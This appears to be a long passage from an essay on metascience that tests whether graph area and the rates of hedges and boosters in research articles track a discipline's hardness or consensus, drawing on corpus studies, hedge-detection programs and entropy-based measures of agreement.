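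That impression fits poorly with the figures from Smith and colleagues, in which economics ranked sixth of seven for hardness and graph use followed the ranking closely. Perhaps economists draw most of their curves in textbooks and lectures, which a survey of journals does not cover. The hardness rating of economics also varies. Storer grouped it with botany and zoology as medium hard, whereas the later ratings put it below psychology.

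Marshall's curves and the gut trace would add equally to a journal's FGA if a measurer counted both as graphs. But a demand curve is easier to challenge, because a critic can dispute the assumptions behind it without buying any equipment, and economists often do. A stricter measure that counted only graphs of observations would fit Latour's explanation better, though measurers would have to decide how to treat figures like Jevons's, which combine observations with a curve drawn by judgement.

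Behaviour analysts draw many graphs of observations because their method calls for them. The psychologist B. F. Skinner based his early findings on cumulative records, in which a line rises with every response a subject makes, so a steeper slope means faster responding. Later behaviour analysts continued to study subjects one at a time. They establish that an effect is real by controlling the conditions and repeating the experiment, where other psychologists would compare group averages with a statistical test. This method makes graphs a large part of the analysis.

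Not every behavioural journal has a high FGA, though. In the survey by Kubina and colleagues, the most established journals scored well above the group as a whole, and journals with less graph area generally gave more space to tables. Researchers who write for these leading journals may agree with one another more than their colleagues do. A simpler explanation is that the journals are stricter about plotting each subject. Measuring FGA can't distinguish between these explanations, but the poor agreement between readers of such graphs is some evidence against the first.

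### The type of data as a rival explanation

The idea that some data suit graphs better than others is old. In *The Image of Objectivity*, Daston and Galison quote the French physiologist E. J. Marey, who in 1878 expected graphs to replace every other form of expression for "a movement or change of state". That phrase fairly describes what instruments record in physics, chemistry and physiology, but not an interview, a court judgment or a survey of religious affiliation.

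On this account, agreement isn't needed to explain the hierarchy of graph use. Physicists plot because their instruments produce series of readings, and sociologists print tables because many of their variables are categories. The same cause would explain the pattern within psychology. As further evidence, *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* found that quantitative biology grouped with physics-related fields by its figures, although its citations set it apart.

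How strong would the influence of data have to be? If the type of data affects both graph use and hardness ratings, and nothing else connects them, then

r(graphs, hardness) = r(data, graphs) × r(data, hardness)

To produce a correlation of 0.97, the two correlations on the right would each have to be about 0.985. Dividing the fields into four with instrument data and three without would produce only about 0.75, so the explanation has to allow for degrees of use, with psychologists using continuous recordings more than sociologists and less than biologists, which is plausible. The two correlations may also not need to be so high, because the true correlation between graph use and hardness could be as low as 0.80, which two correlations of 0.89 would produce.

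Defenders of graph use as a marker can reply that the type of data a field produces is connected to how hard the field is. A field whose researchers can isolate a phenomenon, vary one condition and record a continuous response has much of what people mean by "hard". If instruments also help to produce agreement, as Collins argued, then controlling for data type would remove part of what the marker is supposed to measure.

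This reply works for hardness, since FGA can be used to guess how academics will rate an empirical field without knowing why the two are related. It helps much less with measuring consensus. If instruments produce both graphs and agreement, FGA is a rough sign of how far a field relies on instruments, and it will mislead in fields that have instruments without agreement or agreement without instruments. Mathematicians agree without instruments. Macroeconomists can easily plot long numerical series for inflation and output, but they still dispute what drives them.

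A better test would compare fields that collect similar data but differ in how much their members agree. If the fields with more agreement still printed more graphs, data type could not be the whole explanation. Following a single dispute would also help, provided the instruments stayed much the same. If agreement leads to graphs, graph area should rise as the dispute is settled. Latour's neutrino example suggests that it would fall, because critics would no longer demand a separate display for each part of the apparatus.

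## Hedges and boosters in eight disciplines

Graph area is a poor marker of hardness for fields that have few measurements to plot, such as philosophy and pure mathematics. But in every field, most sentences in a research article make a claim that the author can soften, strengthen or leave alone. Counting the words that soften or strengthen claims therefore gives a marker for any discipline.

### Softened, strengthened and plain claims

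The sentence "The drug may lower blood pressure" contains one hedge, "may". "The results clearly demonstrate that the drug lowers blood pressure" contains two boosters, "clearly" and "demonstrate".

"The drug lowers blood pressure" contains neither a hedge nor a booster, but its author may be just as confident as someone who writes "clearly demonstrate". Writers may use few boosters because they see no need to insist, so a low booster rate is not a sign of doubt.

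Hedges and boosters include verbs ("suggest", "prove"), adverbs ("perhaps", "obviously"), adjectives ("possible", "certain") and nouns ("possibility", "fact"). Many of these words also have other uses, so somebody has to read each occurrence before counting it. For example, "show" is a booster in "the study shows that the theory is wrong" but not in "the map shows the river".

### Hyland's counts

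In *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, the linguist Ken Hyland (1998) counted hedges and boosters in 56 research articles and interviewed researchers in the same fields. He used seven articles from each of eight disciplines, with each article in a discipline taken from a different leading journal, for a total of about 330,000 words. Four of the disciplines are usually called soft (marketing, philosophy, applied linguistics and sociology) and four hard (biology, physics, electrical engineering and mechanical engineering).

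*Stance and engagement* (Hyland, 2005) reported on a larger collection from the same disciplines, with 240 articles (three from each of ten leading journals per discipline) and 1.4 million words. Hyland compiled 320 search items from earlier research, grammars and the most frequent expressions in the articles. The list also covered other ways writers show themselves or address readers, such as "I", "unfortunately" and direct questions. A program found each occurrence, Hyland checked it in context, and a colleague independently checked a sample.

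These are Hyland's rates per 1,000 words, with two further columns calculated from them:

| Field | Hedges | Boosters | Both together | Hedges per booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 | 27.1 | 2.8 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 | 28.2 | 1.9 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 6.2 | 24.2 | 2.9 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 5.1 | 19.8 | 2.9 |
| Biology | 13.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 | 15.6 | 1.6 |
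| Electrical engineering | 9.6 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| *Soft average* | 17.8 | 7.0 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| *Hard average* | 10.3 | 4.5 | 14.8 | 2.3 |

Each of the four soft fields has a higher hedge rate than any of the four hard ones. If hedging had nothing to do with hardness, the soft fields would take the top four places one time in 70. Boosters separate the groups almost as well, except that physicists use more of them than sociologists.

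Writers in soft fields use more hedges and more boosters than writers in hard fields. If they were simply less sure of their claims, they would hedge more but boost less. The number of hedges per booster is nearly the same in the two groups, and it does not follow hardness from field to field. Physics has 1.6 hedges per booster, philosophy 1.9 and biology 3.5, so ranking the eight fields by this ratio would make biology the softest. Soft and hard fields therefore differ in how often writers state their stance, rather than in how doubtful that stance is.

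Hedges and boosters are only loosely correlated across the eight fields. The correlation is 0.66, but with so few points its 95 per cent interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.93. Biologists, for example, hedge more than physicists but use fewer boosters.

The table is also weak evidence about the order of fields within each group. Only physics, biology and sociology also appear in Lodahl and Gordon's hardness survey. Their hedge rates are in the expected order, which would happen by chance one time in six. Their booster rates are not in the expected order, because physics has the highest of the three.

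The rates may also come from fewer articles than they seem to. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) gives hedge rates for the original 56 articles, and these match the later rates for marketing, philosophy, applied linguistics, biology and physics. The two engineering values are swapped, and only sociology has a new value, 13.3 instead of 14.7. A collection more than four times as large would be very unlikely to produce so many of the same figures to the decimal place, so the later table probably reuses most of the earlier counts. With 13.3, sociology falls just below biology and the soft and hard fields no longer separate cleanly, although the average for the soft fields drops only from 17.8 to 17.5.

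### Two and a half times, or 1.7

Hyland writes in *Disciplines and Discourses* that soft fields have about two and a half times as many hedges and boosters as hard ones. But the table in the same chapter gives 24.8 per 1,000 words for soft fields and 14.8 for hard ones, which is 1.7 times as many.

The larger figure probably comes from counts per article. In the 56-article sample, articles in soft fields averaged 121 hedges and those in hard fields 50, a ratio of 2.4. But articles in soft fields are also longer, averaging about 7,200 words in the larger collection, compared with 3,900 in hard fields.

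The philosophy articles averaged 137 hedges each and the physics articles 36. The philosophy articles had nearly four times as many because they were about twice as long and had about twice as many hedges per 1,000 words. Differences in article length also affect Hyland's figure that over 70 per cent of all hedges occurred in the soft fields.

Fanelli and Glänzel found that article length is itself a marker of hardness. Combining it with hedges per article would therefore count length twice, so 1.7 is the better estimate of the difference in hedging and boosting. Hyland also finds that philosophers, marketing researchers and linguists hedge at more than twice the rate of physicists and engineers, but this comparison leaves out sociology and biology, the two fields closest to the boundary.

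### Why soft fields state more stance

Hyland attributes the difference to how much background readers share. Research in the natural sciences needs expensive equipment and long training, so it tends to concentrate in a few places, and scientists stay with a problem for years. Their readers usually know the earlier work and can judge whether the authors applied a method properly, so a physicist can report a measurement and let readers decide how far to trust it.

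Researchers in soft fields have less control over their variables and fewer agreed grounds for accepting a claim. Their readers are also often more varied. A marketing researcher told Hyland that he or she wrote for professionals as well as academics, and an applied linguist mentioned drawing on psychology and sociology that linguists might not know. Such writers have to show which claims are tentative and argue harder for the ones they want readers to accept, so they use more hedges and boosters.

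This applies Kuhn's argument about foundations to stance, and it explains why the rates of hedges and boosters rise together, which a difference in confidence would not explain. Philosophy fits this explanation less well. Hyland exempts it from his description of soft fields as having mixed readerships, yet philosophers use more hedges and boosters combined than writers in any other discipline in the table. Their readers may have similar training and still dispute one another's premises.

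The interviews show that writers choose their stance deliberately. A physicist said findings are more convincing when the author ties them closely to the results. A biologist said colleagues discourage people from committing themselves too strongly, because their papers might not get published. One sociologist avoided "suggest", believing that nobody knows the work of people who write that way. Another aimed for a strong, committed voice "even when I'm uncertain". If that is common, writers sometimes use boosters to hide doubt. The interviews are good evidence that disciplines have different norms, but they can't establish whether those norms come from shared methods or from imitating successful colleagues.

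Hyland also argues that scientists keep themselves out of the text so that their results seem independent of whoever obtained them. The rates for first-person words such as "I" and "our" support this only in part. Mechanical engineers use 1.0 per 1,000 words, but physicists use 5.5, the same as marketing researchers and more than sociologists (4.3). A reluctance to mention themselves is evidently not why physicists avoid hedges.

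Scientists do seem to avoid presenting a claim as a personal opinion. *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Hedges and Boosters in English Academic Articles* (Takimoto, 2015), which used a later sample, found "think" 1.3 times per 1,000 words in the humanities and 0.03 times in the natural sciences. "Indicate", which lets an author attribute a claim to the data, had the opposite pattern, appearing 0.15 times per 1,000 words in the humanities and 0.8 times in the natural sciences.

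Comparing textbooks with articles gives more direct evidence that hedging depends on how settled a claim is. In three disciplines, Hyland found hedges almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks. This compares the core of each discipline with its research frontier, but the readers also differ. Students are in no position to refute a textbook, so its author has less reason to be careful, even about a disputed claim. The difference between these genres is also larger than the difference between soft and hard fields, so a study that compared articles from one field with textbooks from another could easily get the order of the two fields wrong.

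The structure of articles could have a similar effect within a single genre. Takimoto cites earlier work on medical papers in which discussion sections had the most hedges and methods sections the fewest. Suppose that philosophers and physicists both use 18 hedges per 1,000 words when they argue and 5 when they describe procedures and results. A philosophy article that is all argument would average 18. A physics article with 60 per cent of its words on procedures and results would average 0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 5 = 10.2. These invented rates nearly reproduce the real gap, even though both groups hedge equally often when doing the same kind of writing. Hyland acknowledges that counting hedges across whole articles cannot show where they cluster, but warns against treating methods sections as free of persuasion.

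### Repeating the count

Takimoto repeated the 1998 study with 56 new articles, one from each of seven leading journals in eight disciplines. Chemistry replaced biology, and all the authors were native speakers of English. The rates per 1,000 words were:

| Field | Hedges | Boosters | Hedges per booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 40.4 | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Marketing | 26.0 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Sociology | 25.6 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
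| Linguistics | 23.5 | 11.9 | 2.0 |
| Physics | 21.2 | 9.7 | 2.2 |
| Mechanical engineering | 17.6 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Chemistry | 16.8 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Electrical engineering | 13.8 | 9.0 | 1.5 |

The main result held up well. Every soft field had more hedges and more boosters than every hard field. The soft fields again had 1.7 times as many of the two combined, though the ratio falls to 1.4 without philosophy. Physics, the hardest of the eight by reputation, had the most hedges and boosters of the four hard fields.

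The number of hedges per booster again did not vary consistently with hardness. It was slightly higher in the hard fields this time, whereas in Hyland's table it was slightly higher in the soft ones. Electrical engineering went from 3.0 to 1.5 and physics from 1.6 to 2.2, so the ratio varies too much between samples to describe a field well.

Takimoto also found more hedging overall, with 23.9 hedges per 1,000 words where Hyland had found 14.6, and Takimoto's physicists hedged more than Hyland's marketing researchers. Part of the difference probably comes from the word list. Takimoto counted "theory" as a hedge and "truth" and "evidence" as boosters, although a native speaker checked that each case expressed doubt or certainty. Philosophers often write about truth as a subject, which may have raised their booster rate. But "truth" occurred 291 times in the whole sample, and even if every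 case was in philosophy, removing them would only lower the field's booster rate from 28.8 to about 22.5, still nearly twice the rate of any other field.

Even Hyland's own figures vary with the sample and the way of counting. In 26 articles on cell and molecular biology, Hyland found that hedging made up more than 20 words per 1,000, compared with 13.6 for biology in the table. A phrase such as "it is possible that" may count as one hedge but several words, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Rates from different studies are not comparable unless the researchers used the same list of hedges and the same counting rules. To place a new field on Hyland's scale, a researcher would also have to recount articles from some of the original disciplines.

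### Quantitative and qualitative research

Hard and soft fields differ in almost everything, including their subjects, data, journals and authors' training. Hu and Cao (2015), in *Disciplinary and Paradigmatic Influences on Interactional Metadiscourse in Research Articles*, kept more of these factors constant. They took 120 articles from applied linguistics, education and psychology, with 20 quantitative and 20 qualitative studies from each. They coded only the text after the methods section, by hand, which reduces the problem of differently structured articles.

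Researchers in psychology, applied linguistics and education hedged at almost the same rate, between 8.6 and 9.3 times per 1,000 words. Psychologists used about half as many boosters (1.5 per 1,000 words) as researchers in applied linguistics (3.0) and education (3.1). That fits the idea that psychology is the hardest of the three, but two people coding the same articles agreed less well on boosters than on hedges.

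Type of research accounted for about a third of the variation in hedging, and discipline for less than one per cent. Quantitative articles had 11.6 hedges and 3.3 boosters per 1,000 words, compared with 6.5 and 1.9 in qualitative articles.

These results are a serious problem for hedging as a marker of hardness. A field is often called hard partly because it is quantitative. If Hyland's explanation is right, quantitative researchers should be able to leave more unstated, and so hedge less, because they share standard statistical methods. Instead they used 1.8 times as many hedges as their qualitative colleagues. That difference is about as large as the one between soft and hard fields, but in the opposite direction.

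Hu and Cao attribute the difference to what each kind of research assumes about knowledge. Quantitative researchers generally assume a single reality that they can study objectively, while qualitative researchers hold that people construct multiple realities. Researchers who estimate one true value from a sample have an obvious reason to say how far off the estimate might be, while those who interpret interviews may have less reason to. On this account, a hedge can reflect method as much as disagreement.

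A field's mix of methods could therefore change its score by itself. At these rates, a field would have 10.5 hedges per 1,000 words if 80 per cent of its articles were quantitative, and 7.5 if 20 per cent were. In both samples, though, boosters rose along with hedges. Quantitative articles had 3.6 hedges per booster and qualitative ones 3.5, so the groups again differed in how often they expressed doubt or certainty, but hardly at all in the balance between the two.

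In Hu and Cao's data, the standard deviation within each discipline was about 4.5 hedges per 1,000 words. If Hyland's articles varied as much, the average of seven articles would have a standard error of 4.5 ÷ √7, or 1.7. That is larger than the gap of 1.1 between sociology and biology, so we can't tell from Hyland's table which of the two hedges more. The gap between all the soft and all the hard articles is much more reliable. With 28 articles on each side, the gap is more than 7 and its standard error is about 1.2.

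### Telling disciplines apart by stance

If hedges and boosters are good markers, a program should be able to use them to tell hard articles from soft ones. In *Do Formal Stance Strategies Reveal Disciplinary Variation in Professional Scientific Writing?*, Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra tested a wider set of stance features on 1.6 million words of articles from 2016 to 2020. The hard fields were chemistry, physics, mathematics and engineering, and the soft ones were business studies, history, linguistics and political science.

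The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict whether an article was hard or soft from the frequencies of nine kinds of feature, then removed those that didn't improve the prediction. Five remained: stance adverbs such as "probably", words of attitude such as "surprisingly", and clauses that follow certain verbs, adjectives or nouns, as in "the fact that". Given one soft and one hard article, the model rated the soft one as more likely to be soft about 93 per cent of the time. Grouping the eight disciplines by these five features alone produced two groups that matched the hard and soft labels exactly.

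The match is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had chosen the five features for how well they separated hard from soft disciplines in the same articles. A stronger test would apply the model to new articles, or to disciplines not used to build it.

Hedges and boosters were among the features that dropped out of the model. They may still carry information, because the categories overlap. "Probably", "perhaps" and "generally" were counted as both hedges and stance adverbs, and stance adverbs stayed in the model. But the result suggests that the total number of hedges is a cruder marker than some types of hedge. Adverbs of likelihood were more than twice as frequent in soft fields as in hard ones. "Can", "could", "may" and "might" together had almost the same rate in both, 5.6 and 5.4 per 1,000 words, and were more common in physics (7.0) than in history (3.3).

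It is unclear whether the hard or soft sciences used more hedges overall. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra write that hedges were significantly more frequent in the hard sciences, which would contradict both Hyland and Takimoto. They write the same about modal verbs, but their own table gives higher rates in the soft sciences, so their statement about hedges may also be a mistake.

Their results for mathematics also show a problem with counting boosters. Clauses after verbs of certainty, as in "prove that" and "show that", occurred 3.1 times per 1,000 words in mathematics, about twice the average for the soft fields. A mathematician who writes "we prove that" is usually introducing a proof that readers can check line by line, while a sociologist who writes that a survey proves something is asking for more trust, yet each sentence adds one booster to the count.

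## What a hedge can express besides doubt

Hedges are even harder to interpret than boosters, because writers who are sure of a claim often have good reasons to soften it anyway.

### Four reasons to write "may"

According to Hyland, writers use hedges mainly to state claims precisely, to protect themselves in case they are wrong, and to show respect for readers, who will decide whether to accept the claim. Stating a claim precisely can mean admitting doubt about whether it is true, or stating a quantity no more exactly than the evidence allows.

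Researchers who write "The drug may prevent about a third of relapses" might have tested only 40 patients and be unsure whether the drug works. Or they might have tested 10,000 and be sure that it works, but write "may" because it helps some patients and not others, and "about" because their estimate runs from 31 to 35 per cent. With the same large trial, they might hedge to protect their reputations, because another promising drug failed after its developers had praised it. Or they might hedge out of deference, if many of their readers have spent their careers on a rival treatment and a flat statement would seem to dismiss their opinions.

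In every case the sentence has two hedges in nine words. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need the trial data and some idea of what the authors believed and whom they expected to read the paper. Even that may not be enough, since Hyland accepts that it is often impossible to find a single motive for a hedge. In 1953 Watson and Crick introduced the double helix with the words "We wish to suggest a structure". Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) use this example in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* and note that people still argue about whether the two men meant to be modest.

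Some of these uses are more relevant to consensus than others. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, distinguishes how well the evidence supports a claim, how strongly the authors word it, and how widely other researchers accept it. Consensus is the last of these, but a count of hedges measures the wording. Hedges that express doubt about the evidence reveal little about consensus, because everyone in a field can agree that a measurement is inconclusive. Hedges used for protection or deference are more relevant, since they depend on the objections an author expects. But they also depend on manners, which can differ between fields with the same level of agreement.

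The grammar of a hedge gives some clues to the writer's motive. "We suggest" presents a claim as the authors' own view and leaves room for others, whereas "it seems that" distances them from the claim. But a mechanical engineer told Hyland that impersonal formulas are "just conventional ways of expressing inference", so a writer may choose one out of habit. Protective hedging can also occur without a worried author. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that language models revising a paragraph added the most qualifications when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They checked 60 qualifications and found that 36 were redundant.

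Readers don't treat every hedge as doubt either. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), trained annotators rated how certain findings from abstracts and news stories sounded on a six-point scale. The number of hedges correlated with these ratings at 0.55, so it accounted for about 30 per cent of their variation. The correlation is probably lower in ordinary text, because Pei and Jurgens chose the first 1,000 findings so that half contained at least one hedge. Uncertainty about whether something was true or likely reduced the ratings sharply, but uncertainty about a number reduced them only slightly. So in the sentence about the drug, "may" would probably sound much more doubtful than "about", though each counts as one hedge.

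### Genre, language and audience within a field

If hedging depends on what writers expect from their readers, it should vary within a field whenever the readers or the purpose of the text change. Claims differ in strength even between sections of the same article. Thelwall gave a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, the full text of articles from eight journals and asked it to rate the strength of the main claim from 1 to 10 in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. About 14,000 articles had all three sections. In six journals, which cover subjects such as agronomy, electronics and healthcare, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, it was about equally strong in all three sections.

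The choice of section therefore affects comparisons between fields. Thelwall also found the weakest claims overall in the humanities and social sciences. If authors in harder fields strengthen their claims in the abstract and those in softer fields do not, the gap between fields will be larger in abstracts than in discussions. But the scores are only indirect evidence of how people would read the articles. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, because the aim was to learn how language models interpret claims. The model may also have scored some articles on their topic instead of their wording.

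Thelwall found that boosters were more common in journals where hedges were rarer, which seems to conflict with Hyland's table, where soft fields had more of both. But the model only classified articles by whether they contained any hedges or boosters, so an article with one "clearly" counted the same as an article with fifty. Those classifications can't be used to tell whether the rates of hedges and boosters rise together.

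*The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) describes a collection of biomedical texts in which linguists marked hedges by hand. Hedges appeared in 17.7 per cent of sentences in abstracts and 19.4 per cent in full papers. The difference is small, and there were only nine full papers, on different topics from the abstracts. Methods sections lower the figure for full papers, so the gap between abstracts and discussions is probably larger. Hedging also varies with the type of article. Hyland cites a study of medical writing in which editorials and review articles contained more hedges than research papers and case reports, so a field could look softer just because its journals print more reviews.

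Language and audience can make as much difference as discipline. Donadio and Passariello (2022), in *Hedges and boosters in English and Italian medical research articles*, counted hedges by hand in 29 English and 29 Italian articles from cardiology, oncology and psychiatry. The English articles had 7.86 hedges per 1,000 words and the Italian ones 4.73, a ratio of 1.7. Hyland's table shows the same ratio between soft and hard fields, although all the articles here are about medicine.

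The oncology articles were an exception, with 6.55 hedges per 1,000 words in Italian and 6.09 in English. Donadio and Passariello found no recognised oncology journal in Italian, so they used position papers from a medical association, which argue for a course of action. Without oncology, the rates are 9.0 in English and 4.2 in Italian, and the ratio of English to Italian rises to 2.2, so including a different genre hid part of the gap between the languages.

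Donadio and Passariello attribute the gap to the wider, international readership of English journals. The languages themselves are another possible cause, since Italian writers can also express doubt through the ending of a verb. Alghamdi and Alyousef (2022), in *The Construction of Knowledge Claims in Three Disciplines*, avoided this problem by studying only articles in English. They compared the results and discussion sections of 90 articles on journalism, law and political science by writers at Arab institutions and writers in English-speaking countries. The writers at Arab institutions used significantly fewer hedges, but the difference in boosters was not significant. These writers may have learned different habits of persuasion, and Alghamdi and Alyousef cite earlier work that describes assertion as characteristic of Arabic rhetoric. A field's hedge rate could therefore change with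 where its authors come from, even if they agree as much as before.

Pei and Jurgens analyzed about 266,000 findings from abstracts. Even after they controlled for field, findings also sounded more certain in journals with lower citation rates and in papers with more authors. Team size could explain some of the differences between disciplines, because physicists often write in large groups and philosophers usually write alone. Larger teams may sound more certain because their results are firmer, or because many members are too far from the experiment to know its weaknesses.

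### Hedging in science and in the news

Linguists who compare disciplines associate frequent hedging with soft fields, but scholars who compare research articles with popular writing have often treated it as a sign of science. Choi and colleagues relied on the second view. They planned to use hedging to measure whether supporters or opponents of genetically modified crops adopted a more scientific tone in the debate, but first they had to check that scientists hedge more than journalists.

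Earlier evidence was mixed. In 1986 Jeanne Fahnestock compared research reports with popular accounts of the same work and found that the popular accounts dropped hedges. In 1999 Teppo Varttala found that hedges were also typical of popular articles on medicine.

The two views of hedging are compatible in principle. A physicist could hedge more than a journalist writing about the same experiment, because the physicist's readers can challenge the claim. But the same physicist could still hedge less than a sociologist, whose expert readers share fewer assumptions.

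Choi and colleagues found some evidence that scientists do not hedge more than journalists. They collected 648 scientific abstracts and 928 newspaper articles on modified crops, and two people labelled 100 sentences from each source as certain or uncertain. The two agreed on 153 usable sentences, of which 20 per cent from abstracts and 28 per cent from newspapers were uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 5 points higher in abstracts to 21 points higher in newspapers, so the sample doesn't show which source hedges more. They would have needed about 440 sentences from each source to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points.

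Pei and Jurgens had much more data. They matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with descriptions of the same findings in news stories, and used a trained language model to estimate how certain each description sounded. The news versions sounded less certain. In a manual check, 63 of 70 pairs described the same finding, so mismatched pairs probably don't explain the result.

Some of this difference may reflect how journalists present information rather than how cautious they are. Pei and Jurgens suggest that journalists replace exact figures with words such as "roughly" to make a story easier to read. Choi and colleagues used labelling rules that treat vague attributions, such as "some people claim", as uncertain, and reporters write many of these because they report other people's opinions. Both studies compared news with abstracts, where scientists in many fields state their claims more strongly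 than in the discussion. A comparison with full articles might give the opposite result.

### How software finds hedges

The simplest program for counting hedges searches a text for words on a list and counts every match. It would count "may" in "Participants may leave at any time", where it gives permission, and "could" in "Before the stroke, the patient could walk unaided", where it describes a past ability. Vincze and colleagues give the example of fly larvae that "appear" two days after their siblings, where the word means "emerge".

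The meaning of a word can also depend on the type of text. In BioScope, "or" expressed uncertainty in 98 per cent of its uses in doctors' notes on X-rays and other scans, where a doctor might write "viral or reactive airways disease". In scientific abstracts, it did so in only 9 per cent. Counting "or" as a hedge would therefore work well for the notes but be wrong for most uses in the abstracts.

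Word lists also miss doubt that writers express in other ways. "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no hedges by Pei and Jurgens's count, yet it casts strong doubt on a causal claim. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (Chen, Song and Heo, 2017) discusses a sentence about "conflicting results" in research on stomach disease in patients with HIV. The sentence has none of the usual hedges, but "conflicting results" is a more direct sign of disagreement than "may". To find more such expressions, Chen and colleagues started with a short list of words, used software to find others with similar meanings, and had two people judge the suggestions. They also note that some researchers regard a citation as a hedge, because it passes responsibility for the claim to someone else.

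Trained classifiers use context to avoid some of these errors. They can learn from marked examples which words and surroundings usually go with doubt. To create such examples for BioScope, two linguists independently marked the shortest word or phrase that expressed doubt and the part of the sentence it affected, and a third settled their disagreements. Marking phrases as well as single words let them include expressions such as "raises the question of", in which no single word is a hedge.

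Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, report on a contest in which 23 teams built such programs. The main task was to decide whether each sentence in a set of biology papers or Wikipedia paragraphs was uncertain. The organisers scored the programs on precision, the share of flagged sentences that really were uncertain, and recall, the share of uncertain sentences that a program flagged. They combined the two into an F-score:

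F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best F-score was 86.4 per cent for biology and 60.2 for Wikipedia. The leading biology programs decided whether each word was a hedge by examining it and its neighbours. On Wikipedia, where writers express uncertainty in more varied ways, programs that classified whole sentences by the words they contained did better.

A high F-score doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between two kinds of text. The share of sentences that a program flags is

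flagged share = true share × recall ÷ precision

Maria Georgescul's program, which won the Wikipedia task, had a recall of 51.7 per cent and a precision of 72.0 per cent on Wikipedia. In biology, its recall was 91.0 per cent and its precision 69.1 per cent. In the test data, 23.2 per cent of Wikipedia sentences and 15.8 per cent of biology sentences were uncertain. Multiplying each share by recall and dividing by precision shows that the program would have flagged 16.7 per cent of sentences in Wikipedia and 20.8 per cent in biology. Biology would therefore have appeared more uncertain than Wikipedia, although it was less uncertain.

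Choi and colleagues used Georgescul's method for their larger comparison and had similar problems. After training on biology texts, the program had an F-score of 87.8 on other biology texts but only 60 on the writing about modified crops. It flagged 19 per cent of sentences from newspapers and 16 per cent of sentences from abstracts. When they adjusted it to fit their hand-labelled sentences, the figures changed to 14 and 15 per cent, which reversed the order. They treated both results as unreliable and did not go on to compare supporters with opponents.

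Newer language models use context better, but not well enough to remove the problem. Pei and Jurgens trained one to predict annotators' ratings of certainty, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.57 with the ratings on a random sample of findings. A simpler model that used only the frequency of each hedge had a correlation of about zero. Building an accurate detector for a new field or genre may also take 3,000 to 5,000 hand-labelled sentences, according to an estimate cited by Chen and colleagues.

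### Why rates from different lists are not comparable

Even if software made no mistakes, researchers would still have to agree on what to count. An early study using a handmade list estimated that 11 per cent of sentences in abstracts from MEDLINE, a medical database, were speculative. The figure for abstracts in BioScope was 17.7 per cent. The two studies used different rules and samples, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that biomedical writers had become more cautious.

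The number of hedges and boosters in the sentence "Some patients clearly improved" depends on the coding scheme. On Hyland's list, "clearly" is a booster and "some" is not a hedge, so the sentence has one booster and no hedges. Alghamdi and Alyousef used a scheme that can count "some" as a hedge, which gives one of each. The Wikipedia guidelines in the CoNLL task allow annotators to mark both words as signs of uncertainty, because writers may use "clearly" to cover for missing evidence. A program trained on those labels would therefore count as doubt some words that Hyland counts as certainty.

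Studies also report hedging in different units. BioScope's abstracts and full papers contain 3,483 marked hedges in 14,541 sentences, which Choi and colleagues report average about 30 words each. That is roughly 8 hedges per 1,000 words, well below Hyland's 13.6 for biology. Putting the BioScope figure into Hyland's table would make biologists appear to hedge slightly less than mechanical engineers.

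Hyland's and Takimoto's counts suggest that no fixed factor converts hedge rates from one word list to another. Takimoto's hedge rate was 2.2 times Hyland's for philosophy and physics, but only 1.3 times for marketing and applied linguistics. Some of this variation comes from the small samples of articles, but some probably arises because a word that only one researcher counts is common in one field and rare in another. Anyone who recounts old articles to place a new field on Hyland's scale should therefore also check by hand how often the list is wrong in each field.

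## Checks against other measures of agreement

Graph area and hedge rates both roughly follow a field's reputation for hardness, but neither measures whether its researchers agree. A few groups have tried to measure agreement more directly, using how concentrated a field's vocabulary is or how often its authors mention a dispute. If graph use and hedging reflect consensus, papers in fields with more agreement on these measures should contain more graphs and fewer hedges.

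### Agreement as concentrated vocabulary

Evans and colleagues reasoned that researchers who share theories and methods keep using the same words for them, while competing schools each bring their own. They measured this concentration with Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. Entropy is highest when every word in a corpus is equally common, and falls as a few words come to dominate. Their score is

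consensus = 1 − H ÷ ln V, where H = −Σ p ln p

Here V is the number of distinct words, p is each word's share of the corpus, and ln V is the highest possible entropy for V words.

Suppose a corpus of 100 words contains only four distinct ones. The first appears 70 times and the others 10 times each, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 and its maximum is ln 4 = 1.39, so the score is 1 − 0.94 ÷ 1.39 = 0.32. If each word appeared 25 times, the entropy would equal its maximum and the score would be 0.

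Evans and colleagues applied the formula to 167,959 records of titles and abstracts from the Web of Science, a database of publications. The records came from a 5 per cent random sample of articles published in eight disciplines between 1991 and 2011. The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences. Within the natural sciences, the order matched the usual one, with physics first. Economics and psychology scored higher than sociology and political science.

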